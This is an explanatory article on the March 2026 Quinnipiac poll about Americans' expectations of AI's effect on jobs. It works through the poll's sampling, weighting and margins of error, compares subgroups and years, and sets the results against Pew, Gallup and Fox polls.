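# The 2026 Quinnipiac survey on AI and jobs: what 70% of Americans expect, and how it compares with the evidence

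## How the survey was done and how to read its numbers

Between 19 and 23 March 2026, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll, which a private university in Connecticut runs and pays for, asked adults across the United States what they expected artificial intelligence (AI) to do to daily life, schools, medicine, war and work. The university released the results on 30 March as the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The three best-known figures are about work. Seventy percent of adults thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities for people. Among adults with a job, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make that job obsolete. Fifteen percent of all adults would be willing to have a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Copies that date these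 figures to July 2026 are wrong. For the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) released on 29 July, interviewers asked registered voters about Iran, Donald Trump and the economy.

Quinnipiac University has run polls since 1988. The poll is part of the university's Office of Marketing and Communications and, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions*, does no work for candidates or outside organizations. For the AI survey, the pollsters worked with the university's schools of business and of computing and engineering. The university gains publicity from the results but has no obvious stake in whether Americans fear or welcome AI. The survey repeated several questions from April 2025, which allows a comparison over one year.

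Quinnipiac asked all adults, including retirees, about job opportunities and AI supervisors, but asked only those who said they were employed about their own jobs. News reports sometimes blur this distinction. TechSpot, a technology news site, began its report by saying that "30% of participants" feared for their jobs, though it gave the correct group further down. The 30% refers to employed adults, who made up 63% of those surveyed, so it equals about 19% of all adults.

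### From phone numbers to a sample

The pollsters used random digit dialing, in which a computer generates telephone numbers at random, both listed and unlisted, and interviewers call them. This produces a probability sample, a random sample in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. People can't volunteer for it, as they can for many online polls. The random selection also justifies reporting a margin of error.

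A method sheet from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes how it reached people for a survey of adults in May, two months after the AI survey. Dynata, a company that supplies survey samples, generates separate sets of landline and cell phone numbers and spreads both across the country's regions by area code. If a call fails, interviewers keep trying, for at least three attempts in all. On landlines, they ask for the adult in the household with the next birthday, so that the sample doesn't overrepresent people who usually answer the phone. In May, 1,184 of the 1,316 interviews took place on cell phones, and the March split was probably similar.

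Live interviewers, some of them students, ask all the questions. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, they dial by hand, call between 5 and 9 p.m. in the respondent's time zone on weekdays, and also call at weekends. Respondents choose English or Spanish, and EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) confirms that the March survey used both languages. Over the five days, the interviewers reached 1,397 adults, 800 of them employed.

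Quinnipiac is simplifying when it tells the public that everyone has an equal chance of being picked. Someone with a landline and a cell phone can be picked through either, an adult who shares a landline with three others is a quarter as likely to be picked through it as someone who has one to themselves, and a person with no phone cannot be picked. Weighting corrects some of this by counting some people's answers for more than one and others' for less, until the sample resembles the population. Quinnipiac first adjusts the mix of landline-only, cell-only and dual households to match estimates from the National Health Interview Survey, a large federal survey. It then adjusts the sample to match Census figures for region, gender, age, education and race. The May sheet lists two further adjustments, to match the 2024 presidential result and the party balance in Quinnipiac's own recent polls.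 The party adjustment is a little circular, because an error common to those earlier polls would pass into the new one.

In the March survey, the 800 employed adults made up 57% of the people interviewed, but weighting raised their share to 63%. A typical worker's answer therefore counted as about 1.1 answers and a typical non-worker's as about 0.87. Non-workers were most likely overrepresented in the interviews because retired people are easier to reach at home and more willing to talk.

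### Margin of error and design effect

Had Quinnipiac drawn a different random set of numbers that week, it would have obtained slightly different percentages. The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that random sampling alone would produce 95% of the time. For a simple random sample, in which every person has the same chance and every answer counts once, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

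where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. Pollsters usually publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 1,397 people that works out at ±2.6 percentage points.

Quinnipiac reports a margin of error of ±3.3 points, "including the design effect", which is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of a poll's estimates. A simple random sample of 1,397 people would have a margin of about ±2.6 points. Variance grows with the square of the margin, so the design effect is (3.3 / 2.6)², or about 1.6. Dividing 1,397 by 1.6 gives an effective sample of about 880, which means the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size. Weighting makes the sample more like the country, but here it reduces precision by about as much as dropping 500 interviews would.

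The same arithmetic applies to the workers and to the 1,191 registered voters. Quinnipiac had released the voters' political answers five days earlier in *More Voters Think War with Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026).

| Group, March 2026 | Interviews | Margin under simple random sampling | Published margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
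| All adults | 1,397 | ±2.6 | ±3.3 | 1.6 | about 880 |
| Employed adults | 800 | ±3.5 | ±4.3 | 1.5 | about 520 |
| Registered voters | 1,191 | ±2.8 | ±3.6 | 1.6 | about 740 |

Because Quinnipiac rounds its margins to one decimal place, the effective sample of all adults could be roughly 855 to 910. The method can be checked against a survey with a published design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48; the formula gives ±3.49. Samples that need less correction lose less precision. Marquette Law School surveyed 982 adults with a design effect of 1.2 and obtained a margin of ±3.4, within a tenth of a point of Quinnipiac's, with about 400 fewer interviews.

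The margin of error is narrower than the published one for figures far from 50%. Based on the effective samples, it is about ±3.0 points for the 70% figure on job opportunities and ±2.4 for the 15% figure on AI supervisors. For the 30% of workers worried about their own jobs, it is about ±3.9, giving a plausible range of 26% to 34%. These margins are too small to change the broad reading of any of the three figures, but chance alone can explain a gap of two or three points between this poll and another.

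Comparisons with 2025 need more care because Quinnipiac has changed how it reports margins of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave ±2.5 points for 1,562 adults and ±3.3 for 867 workers, which are the values for simple random samples, with no allowance for weighting. The 2026 margins include that allowance, which explains most of the difference between the ±2.5 reported in 2025 and the ±3.3 reported in 2026. If the 2025 design effects were like those of 2026, the true margins in 2025 were closer to ±3.1 for adults and ±4.1 for workers.

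The margin of error for a change between two polls is wider than the margin for either poll, because both have sampling error. If the samples are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation for a shift between April 2025 and March 2026 of more than about 4.5 points among all adults, or about 6 points among workers.

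Small groups have wider margins of error because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number interviewed, so a group a quarter the size has twice the margin. The AP-NORC Center (2026) polled on the same five days in March as Quinnipiac and published margins for its party groups. Its margins were ±4.0 points for all 1,150 adults, ±5.9 for 534 Democrats, ±6.7 for 377 Republicans and ±8.8 for 239 independents and others.

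Quinnipiac's release breaks the answers down by generation but doesn't give the number of respondents or the margin of error for each one. The smallest group is almost certainly the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945 and now at least 80 years old. If 100 of the 1,397 respondents belonged to it, and the design effect was again 1.6, its figures would have a margin of error of about ±12 points. With 50 respondents, the margin would be about ±17 or 18 points. Quinnipiac omits the Silent Generation column from the questions for workers, presumably because so few people that old still have jobs.

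### Errors outside the margin

These margins hold only if the people who took part are, after weighting, like the people who did not. Most people pollsters call do not take part. Neither the March release nor the May method sheet includes a response rate, but the general decline in response to polls is well documented. Among people who answered the phone for Gallup's regular social surveys, the share who agreed to an interview fell from 50% in 1997 to 25% in 2017. The trade magazine Campaigns & Elections still listed declining response among the pressures on reputable pollsters in *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026).

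Surveys conducted mostly online can also have low response rates. The AP-NORC Center (2025) recruits a standing panel at random and interviews most of its members online. For a survey in May 2025, 26.1% of sampled households had joined the panel, 77.8% of those had stayed, and 13.7% of the members invited completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these percentages gives a response rate of 2.8%. Higher rates require more time and several ways to reply. Pew Research Center's *2025 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2025) reports a 29% response rate for a survey that invited people by mail and let them answer online, on paper or by phone over more than four months.

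A low rate does not by itself make a poll wrong. The error from nonresponse, before any weighting, is

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share)

so what matters is how far the two groups differ. If 5% of people respond, and 70% of them expect fewer jobs against 66% of everyone else, the poll is 3.8 points too high. That is more than the whole margin of error, and a larger sample would do nothing to reduce it. If the two groups think alike, the error is zero, however few people respond.

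Evidence is mixed on how much people who answer polls differ from those who don't. The Pew Research Center compared phone polls with high-response federal surveys on 13 demographic, lifestyle and health questions, and found the polls as accurate on average in 2016 as in 2012. It also found that taking part had little to do with party, although participants voted more often than nonparticipants. That test is a decade old. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the debate, cites a newer analysis by Tyler and colleagues (2026), which found that Trump supporters were less likely to respond to the 2020 American National Election Study, even though its response rate was 36.7%.

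People who answer a survey about AI may differ from those who don't in ways that age, education and party do not capture. Gallup's Clifton told Marketplace, a US radio program on business, that polling has become harder because people are more difficult to reach and trust organizations less. The Quinnipiac figures would understate pessimism if people who distrust institutions hang up on pollsters and also distrust AI companies, but overstate it if the people who screen their calls are mostly comfortable with new technology. The published results are not enough to tell which effect is larger. However, the true figure would be below half instead of 70% only if nonrespondents differed from respondents by more than 20 points after weighting, and either effect seems unlikely to produce so large a gap.

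The job-opportunities question doesn't specify a date or an amount, so a person who expects a slight dip over thirty years gives the same answer as one who expects mass unemployment by next winter. Early in the AI questions, interviewers described AI as technology that "enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". This description is fair, but it presents AI as a substitute for people some minutes before the subject of jobs comes up.

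The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac numbers its questions in the order it asks them, and the AI section began at question 16. By then, the registered voters in the sample had answered questions on the war with Iran, the state of the economy, their family finances and how hard they would find it to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. One item had included "loss of a job" in a list of financial worries, and 4% chose it. Interviewers then asked all adults how excited and how concerned they were about AI, whether it was moving faster than they had expected, and whether it would do more good or harm. They asked about job opportunities at question 29. In April 2025, they had gone straight from how much people knew about AI to how far they trusted it, without asking about excitement, concern and pace in between. That difference could account for some of the change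 in answers over the year, though probably only a small part.

Question 36, about having an AI supervisor, came directly after three questions about fake videos, AI-generated political ads and whether the respondent had ever shared a video that turned out to be AI-made. Thinking about deception may have made an AI boss a little less appealing. Quinnipiac can't measure that effect because it asked everyone the questions in the same order instead of changing the order for a random group of respondents.

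## What Americans said about job opportunities and their own jobs

The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll included two questions about how AI will affect employment. Interviewers asked all the adults surveyed whether advances in AI were likely to decrease the number of job opportunities for people, increase it, or not make much of a difference. Seventy percent expected a decrease, 18% expected not much of a difference, 7% expected an increase, and 5% gave no answer.

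Interviewers then asked employed people how concerned they were that artificial intelligence may make their jobs obsolete. Ten percent were very concerned, 20% somewhat concerned, 21% not so concerned, and 48% not concerned at all.

### What the two questions measure

The job-opportunities question asked people what they expect, not how they feel about it. Someone who expects fewer openings may dread that, not mind because they have retired, or welcome a world with less work. Quinnipiac measured concern about AI separately, and those answers followed a different age pattern. Members of Gen Z (born from 1997 on) were much more likely than older people to expect fewer job opportunities, at 81%. But 78% of them were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, compared with 81% of millennials, 79% of Gen X and 82% of baby boomers. If the forecast were simply a measure of fear, Gen Z should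 have stood out on both questions.

The question about people's own jobs measures concern, which depends on how much losing the job would hurt as well as how likely it seems. A worker who sees a one-in-twenty risk may be very concerned if a family relies on that wage, and someone certain the job will disappear may not be concerned if they plan to retire in a year. The question also covers only the risk of a job becoming obsolete. AI could hold down a worker's pay, take over the more interesting half of the tasks, or let an employer cut a team from five people to three without making the job obsolete. The 30% may therefore leave out some people who worry about AI at work for these other reasons.

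The 30% of workers amounts to 19% of all adults, since 63% of adults are employed. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University (2026) put the employed share at 67%, which would give 20%, but the 67% must be a misprint because the same row lists 37% as not employed, and the two add up to 104%.

News reports often merged the two questions. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that "growing majorities" of Americans feared AI would take away their jobs. The majority was making a forecast about job opportunities in general, while fewer than a third of workers were concerned about their own jobs. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) gave the answer as "30 percent", but that is the share of workers, not of all Americans. Courthouse News used the 70% figure to illustrate "fears" about employment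 prospects.

In Quinnipiac's release, Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, described Americans as "more worried about what AI may do to the labor market" than about their own jobs. However, interviewers had asked about worry only in relation to people's own jobs.

Some reporters also confused percentage points with percent. The share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, which GovTech called a "14 percent increase". That is an increase of 14 percentage points, or 25%. The same article described the rise from 21% to 30% in the share of workers concerned about their own jobs as almost 10 percent, but it was 9 points, or 43%.

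### Differences between groups

The table below gives the share of each group that expected fewer job opportunities and the share of workers in that group who were very or somewhat concerned about their own jobs. The earlier figures come from the April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Group | Expect fewer opportunities, 2025 | Expect fewer opportunities, 2026 | Workers concerned for own job, 2025 | Workers concerned for own job, 2026 |
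| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone asked | 56% | 70% | 21% | 30% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 61% | 81% | 19% | 26% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 61% | 71% | 24% | 34% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 56% | 67% | 23% | 25% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 56% | 66% | 18% | 35% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 33% | 57% | – | – |
| Republicans | 51% | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Democrats | 65% | 78% | 31% | 24% |
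| Independents | 57% | 73% | 18% | 34% |
| Men | 51% | 65% | 16% | 23% |
| Women | 61% | 74% | 27% | 39% |
| Four-year college degree | 57% | 73% | 25% | 30% |
| No four-year degree | 56% | 68% | 19% | 30% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 57% | 72% | 25% | 30% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 57% | 76% | 21% | 32% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 62% | 71% | 25% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 48% | 63% | 15% | 21% |
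| White-collar workers | 58% | 71% | 25% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 64% | 73% | 20% | 22% |

Each own-job figure is the sum of two rounded percentages, so it can be off by a percentage point. Sampling error is a bigger problem, especially for the small groups. The margins of error below for groups are estimates based on plausible group sizes and the design effects of the full 2026 samples.

In 2026, a majority of every group expected fewer job opportunities, including the least pessimistic groups: the Silent Generation, Republicans and households earning more than $200,000 a year. The 17-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of this size. Among workers, however, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about their own jobs, at 24% and 26%. Independents were more concerned, at 34%.

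Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about the job market, but only 26% of its workers were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 34% of millennials and 35% of baby boomers. The 8-point gap between Gen Z and millennials could be chance. If 150 of the 800 workers belonged to Gen Z and 250 were millennials, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±11 points. It is safer to conclude that young workers show no sign of being more worried about their own jobs than older workers, although young adults are clearly more pessimistic about the market.

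The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* pointed to another oddity, that Gen Z workers were the least likely to use AI in their jobs. Only 21% did, against 37% of millennials and 39% of Gen X. It would be natural to suppose that young workers feel safe because they have not yet met AI at work, but the other groups don't fit that explanation:

- Gen X workers used AI at work the most of any generation and were about as unconcerned as Gen Z.
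- Half of workers with a degree used it and only 22% of those without one, yet 30% of both groups were concerned.
- In households with over $200,000 a year, 62% of workers used AI in their jobs, the highest share in any income group, and 21% were concerned, the lowest.

White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost the same forecast for the job market, with 71% and 73% expecting fewer opportunities. White-collar workers were more likely to be concerned about their own jobs, at 32% compared with 22% of blue-collar workers, though that 10-point gap barely exceeds its margin of error of about ±9 points. The difference is clearer among those who were not concerned at all, who made up 60% of blue-collar workers and 41% of white-collar workers. The share who were very concerned was 9% in both groups. People may associate AI more with software that writes and analyzes than with machines that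 do manual work, which would help explain the difference.

A quarter of workers described their job as neither white-collar nor blue-collar. Quinnipiac left them out of its breakdown by job type, but their level of concern can be roughly estimated from the other figures. White-collar workers made up 39% of all workers and blue-collar workers 34%. For the overall share to reach 30%, about 37% of everyone else must have been concerned, or between 31% and 44% allowing for rounding. The most worried workers may well be those whose jobs fit neither label, but the poll has no further information about what they do.

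Women were more concerned for their own jobs than men, 39% to 23%. With about 400 workers of each sex, the margin of error on that gap would be ±8 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Differences in the type of work could explain a small part of it. Among employed women, 47% had white-collar jobs and 20% blue-collar ones, compared with 32% and 47% of employed men. If men and women in each type of job had worried equally, the difference in job types would have produced about 28% concern among men and 32% among women, a gap of 3 or 4 points rather than 16. Finer differences between occupations might explain more, since "white-collar" covers both payroll clerks and surgeons. Women were also more pessimistic than men about the job market, by 9 points, and more likely to be very concerned about AI in general, by 12.

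Workers with and without a degree were equally likely to be concerned, but those without one were more often *very* concerned (12% against 7%). Overall concern was also similar across income groups, but the share who were very concerned fell steadily from 14% in households with incomes under $50,000 to 6% in those over $200,000, perhaps because richer households could cope better with losing a job.

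### Changes since 2023

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting not much of a difference fell from 24% to 18%. Among workers, the share concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%.

Whether chance could explain these rises depends on the margin of error for each change. With the actual percentages instead of 50%, that is

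margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ the effective samples. For adults, the effective sample was about 880 in 2026 and, if the design effect was the same, about 980 in 2025. For the job-opportunities question this gives

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 980 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 880) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. The rise is therefore 14 points, give or take 4.

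For workers, the effective samples were about 560 and 520, so the 9-point rise in concern about their own jobs has a margin of error of 5.2 points. Both rises are larger than chance would normally produce, although the second could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

This comparison assumes that the 2025 poll had the same design effects as the 2026 poll. That is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. Chance could reasonably explain the 9-point rise only if the 2025 design effect had been about 9 among workers, and the 14-point rise only if it had been about 30 among adults. Design effects in this kind of survey are normally far below either figure.

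Pessimism about job opportunities rose in every group in the table, by between 9 and 24 points. Among Gen Z it rose by 20 points, from level with millennials to 10 points above them. Even if each poll had included only 100 members of Gen Z, the margin of error on that change would be about ±16 points, so pessimism in this group almost certainly increased. It is less certain that their pessimism increased more than other people's.

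Concern about people's own jobs changed less evenly across groups. It rose by 17 points among baby boomers and by 2 among both blue-collar workers and Gen X, but fell by 7 among Democrats. That fall is odd, because Democrats became 13 points more likely over the same months to expect fewer job opportunities. However, each poll included perhaps 200 Democratic workers, so a 7-point change is well within the margin of error, and one or two odd results are to be expected among so many small groups.

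The change in question order may even have made the rise on the job opportunities question smaller. In April 2025, interviewers asked that question right after asking whether people would be comfortable with AI screening job applications, loans and insurance claims and helping the police identify suspects. Those questions were a more direct reminder of AI's power over people's working lives than the ones asked just before the job opportunities question in March 2026, which covered business transparency, government regulation and whose interests AI developers represent.

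Quinnipiac also asked workers about their own jobs in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, and 24% were very or somewhat concerned. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,819 adults for that poll. If about 1,100 of them had jobs, the fall from 24% to 21% by April 2025 was within the margin of error of about ±5 points. Quinnipiac called the result essentially unchanged. The 6-point rise from 2023 to 2026 only just exceeds its margin of error, which is also about ±5 points.

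American workers' concern about their own jobs was flat or slightly down from 2023 to 2025, even as chatbots went from a novelty to a common tool, and then rose within a year. Three polls are too few to establish a trend, and if the 2025 reading was unusually low, the latest rise would look steeper than it was. Quinnipiac has no 2023 figure for the job-opportunities question, so these polls can't show whether expectations for the job market followed the same path.

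### AI use, trust and regulation

Opinion of AI also worsened more broadly over the same year. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their daily lives and from 54% to 64% for education. Yet more people were using it. In March 2026, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37%, and 27% had used it to analyze data, up from 17%. Part of this rise may come from a change in the questionnaire, because in 2025 interviewers skipped the list of uses for anyone who had already said they never used AI tools.

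A similar change in the question makes it hard to track AI use at work. In April 2025, workers chose from a list of frequencies, and 52% said they had used AI for work at least rarely, including 25% who chose "rarely". In March 2026, workers answered a yes-or-no question, and 32% said they were using AI to help them do their jobs. The lower figure may not mean that use fell steeply, because people who seldom use AI may well answer no to a yes-or-no question.

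The share of adults who thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at 21% compared with 22% a year earlier. People can distrust AI's answers and still expect it to reduce job opportunities, because employers decide whether to replace people with AI, and workers may expect them to do so even if the results are poor. Americans became more pessimistic about jobs without feeling better informed about AI. In both years, a little under half thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about it.

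Seventy-four percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69%, a rise barely larger than its margin of error of about ±4 points. Majorities in both parties thought so, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Interviewers asked about regulation in general, so the figure doesn't show how many people would support specific measures such as a tax on automation or limits on layoffs. In a later Quinnipiac University Poll, released on 30 September 2026, 86% supported a more specific proposal, independent safety standards for AI companies.

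Answers about data centers were the only ones in which a sizable group linked AI with new jobs. In March, 24% of adults supported building an AI data center in their community, and 77% of those supporters picked job creation from a list of possible reasons. That is about 18% of all adults, more than twice the share who expected AI to increase job opportunities overall. Expecting jobs from a local data center is compatible with expecting fewer jobs overall, since a data center can bring construction work to one town while the software it runs reduces hiring elsewhere.

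### How both figures can be right

The 2026 gap between 70% and 30% resembles the one in 2025, when 56% of Americans expected fewer jobs nationwide and 21% of workers worried about their own. Triantoro called the 2025 gap the "Workforce Paradox".

Workers were just as pessimistic about the job market as everyone else, so the gap isn't merely a result of interviewers asking all adults about the market but only workers about their own jobs. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer opportunities and 32% were concerned for their own jobs, so at least 39% expected fewer opportunities without being concerned for themselves. The same subtraction gives at least 51% for blue-collar workers.

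These workers could be right both that there will be fewer job opportunities and that their own jobs are safe. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, of whom 100 leave every year to retire or do something else, and normally hire 100 replacements. If AI allows it to manage with 960 people, it needs to hire only 60 this year. Openings fall by 40%, but the workforce shrinks by just 4% and nobody loses a job.

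The people who suffer in this example are those trying to get hired, such as school leavers, graduates, parents returning to work and people who have lost a job elsewhere. That would fit the answers of Gen Z adults, who were all under 30 and more likely than older people to be looking for a first proper job. It would also explain why young people with a job were no more worried about keeping it than older workers were. The employment data for young workers, which a later section examines, test this idea better than the poll does.

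The two answers could also be consistent if AI caused layoffs. If everyone knew that AI would eliminate one job in twenty over the next decade and create none, everyone should answer that opportunities will decrease. But the average worker would face only a 5% risk of losing their job and might reasonably not be concerned, so 30% would be a rather high level of concern.

People may also be too optimistic about themselves. An accountant can believe that AI will replace accountants in general but that their own clients, experience or judgment will protect them. Some will be right, but not everyone can be safer than average, and psychologists have long found that people tend to underestimate their own risks compared with other people's. A later section describes experiments on whether this happens with AI.

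Workers could also be right about their own prospects and too pessimistic about the country's, which would produce the same gap. They know their own jobs well but know most other jobs only from the news, which covers AI's successes and large layoffs more than offices where little has changed.

These explanations cannot be distinguished using Quinnipiac's two questions, because one asks about the direction of a change and the other about a level of concern. A better survey would ask a random sample of workers for the percentage chance that AI will eliminate their own job within, say, five years, and the percentage of all present jobs it will eliminate in that time. The two averages should be about equal. Plumbers could correctly give their own jobs a low chance of disappearing and translators a high one, but these differences would cancel out in the average. If workers on average gave their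 own jobs a 10% chance of disappearing but expected 25% of all jobs to go, at least one of those estimates would be wrong, though it would take later employment figures to tell which.

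## How the answers compare with other polls

In other 2026 polls of Americans, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country ranged from about 60% to 79%. The share who saw a threat to their own job, or to a job in their household, ranged from 18% to 53%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions.

### The national job market

The Pew Research Center (2026) asked the question most similar to Quinnipiac's on job opportunities. In June 2026 it asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent chose fewer jobs, one point more than in Quinnipiac's survey. Five percent chose more jobs, 10% chose not much difference, and 14% chose "not sure", which Pew offered as an answer.

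In the 2026 edition of a regular survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). A March 2026 Fox News poll asked registered voters about the next five years. About six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, one in ten thought the reverse, and a third said it was too soon to say (O'Brien and Sanders, *‘I don’t need help’*, Associated Press, 2026). The table also includes a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, five years before ChatGPT's release.

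| Poll | Subject of the question | Time horizon | Answer options | Mode and sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Number of job opportunities for people | None | Decrease, increase, not much of a difference | Live phone, 1,397 adults | 70% decrease, 7% increase, 18% not much of a difference, 5% no answer |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Jobs in the US | 20 years | Fewer, more, not much difference, not sure | Mostly online, 3,488 adults | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure |
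| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | Number of US jobs | 10 years | Include "reduce" and "increase" | Gallup's standing panel of adults | 79% reduce |
| Fox News, March 2026 | Whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 5 years | Eliminate more, create more, too soon to say | Registered voters | About 60% eliminate more, 10% create more, 33% too soon to say |
| Northeastern-Gallup, autumn 2017 | Whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | None | Eliminate more, create more, no impact | Mail, 3,297 adults | 73% eliminate more, 14% create more, 13% no impact |

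In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of people were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The match with Pew's 71% is a coincidence, because being concerned about job losses is different from expecting them.

### The effect of a "not sure" option

The near-match between Pew's 71% and Quinnipiac's 70% is partly luck as well. Pew gave people an easy way to say they didn't know, and 14% took it. Quinnipiac did not, and only 5% gave no answer. Among people who gave a view, the shares expecting fewer jobs are

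Pew: 71 / (71 + 5 + 10) = 83%

Quinnipiac: 70 / (70 + 7 + 18) = 74%

That 9-point gap is much too large to be sampling error, which would be about ±3 points here. Nearly all of it comes from the middle answer, which 18% chose in Quinnipiac's poll and 10% in Pew's. The two polls nearly match again when that answer is also excluded. Of the people who expected AI to change the number of jobs, 91% in Quinnipiac's poll and 93% in Pew's expected fewer.

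Some people with no opinion probably chose "not much of a difference" at Quinnipiac because it was the closest answer to having no opinion. Moving eight of Pew's 14 "not sure" points to "not much difference" and two to "more jobs" would reproduce Quinnipiac's result to within a point. But that doesn't prove this explanation, because the polls also differed in other ways. A 20-year horizon leaves more time for jobs to disappear, which should raise the share choosing "fewer". People who hear a list of answers over the phone also tend to favor the last one, which in Quinnipiac's question was "not much of a difference".

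The 83% would be right only if unsure people would split like everyone else when pressed. The comparison with Quinnipiac suggests they wouldn't, so the 83% isn't a better estimate of public opinion than the 71%. The calculation is mainly useful for showing why headline figures shouldn't be compared when polls treat undecided people differently.

Fox News's results show the same effect more strongly. A third of voters chose "too soon to say", which is a more comfortable answer than "not sure" because it sounds cautious rather than ignorant. As a result, the share expecting a net loss of jobs was about ten points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll the same month, even though few voters were optimistic. The five-year horizon probably lowered that share too.

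### Why Quinnipiac's figure rose faster

The polls agree less on how quickly opinion has changed. Quinnipiac's figure rose 14 points in the eleven months to March 2026. Bentley-Gallup's rose 6 points in a year, from 73% to 79%. The Pew Research Center's rose 7 points in almost two years, from 64% in August 2024.

Chance could explain some of the difference between the Quinnipiac and Pew results, but the margin of error on Quinnipiac's change is about 4 points, so the rise would be 10 points even at the low end. How the polls treat undecided people explains almost none of the difference. Among people who gave a view, the share expecting fewer jobs still rose more in Quinnipiac's polls, from 60% to 74%, than in Pew's, from 77% to 83%.

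A figure that starts at 73% also has less room to rise than one that starts at 56%. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, meaning the number of people who expect fewer jobs for each person who doesn't. Quinnipiac's odds rose by 83%, from 1.3 to 2.3. Bentley-Gallup's rose from 2.7 to 3.8 and Pew's from 1.8 to 2.4, each by just under 40%. Quinnipiac's increase is still about twice as large, so lack of room explains only a small part of the difference.

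Timing may matter more, because Pew's two surveys fell on either side of Quinnipiac's two. If pessimism dipped in early 2025 and then recovered, Pew would have recorded only the net change. There are some signs of a dip. Bentley-Gallup's figure fell from 75% to 73% in 2025. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs also fell between 2023 and 2025, from 24% to 21% in Quinnipiac's polls and from 22% to 20% in Gallup's. Any of these falls could be due to chance, and a dip of 2 or 3 points is too small to explain the whole gap.

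The time horizon could also have affected the trend. If many people in 2025 thought AI would destroy jobs eventually, but not soon, they would have told Pew that they expected fewer jobs within 20 years. They might have told Quinnipiac, which gave no date, that AI would not make much of a difference. If they later came to expect the losses sooner, their answer to Quinnipiac would change but their answer to Pew would not. The share expecting fewer jobs should therefore rise fastest in the poll with no date, followed by the ten-year question and then the 20-year question. The results did follow this order, but the three polls differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence.

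Quinnipiac's 56% in April 2025 looks low compared with the other polls, but its 70% in 2026 does not. Part of the 14-point rise may therefore be due to an unusually low first reading. A one-year rise of 6 to 10 points would fit the three polls better than a rise of 14.

### Young adults

All three pollsters found that pessimism rose steeply among adults under 30. The Pew figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

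| Poll | Young adults expecting fewer jobs, earlier poll | Young adults, 2026 | All adults, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac (Gen Z) | 61% (2025) | 81% | 70% |
| Bentley-Gallup (ages 18–29) | 62% (2025) | 75% | 79% |
| Pew, in McClain and Park (ages 18–29) | 61% (2024) | 73% | 71% |

Young adults started at almost the same level in all three polls, and their pessimism rose more than that of adults overall in each. But only Quinnipiac found them clearly more pessimistic than their elders in 2026. In Pew's poll, they were about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64, of whom 72% to 74% expected fewer jobs, and more pessimistic only than those 65 and over, at 63%. In the Bentley-Gallup poll, they were less pessimistic than average, and people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic, at 84%. Quinnipiac's Gen Z sample was also small. If it had 200 respondents, its 81% would have a margin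 of error of about ±7 points, which would cover most of the gap with the other two polls. It is safer to conclude that young adults have become as pessimistic as older people than that they have become more pessimistic.

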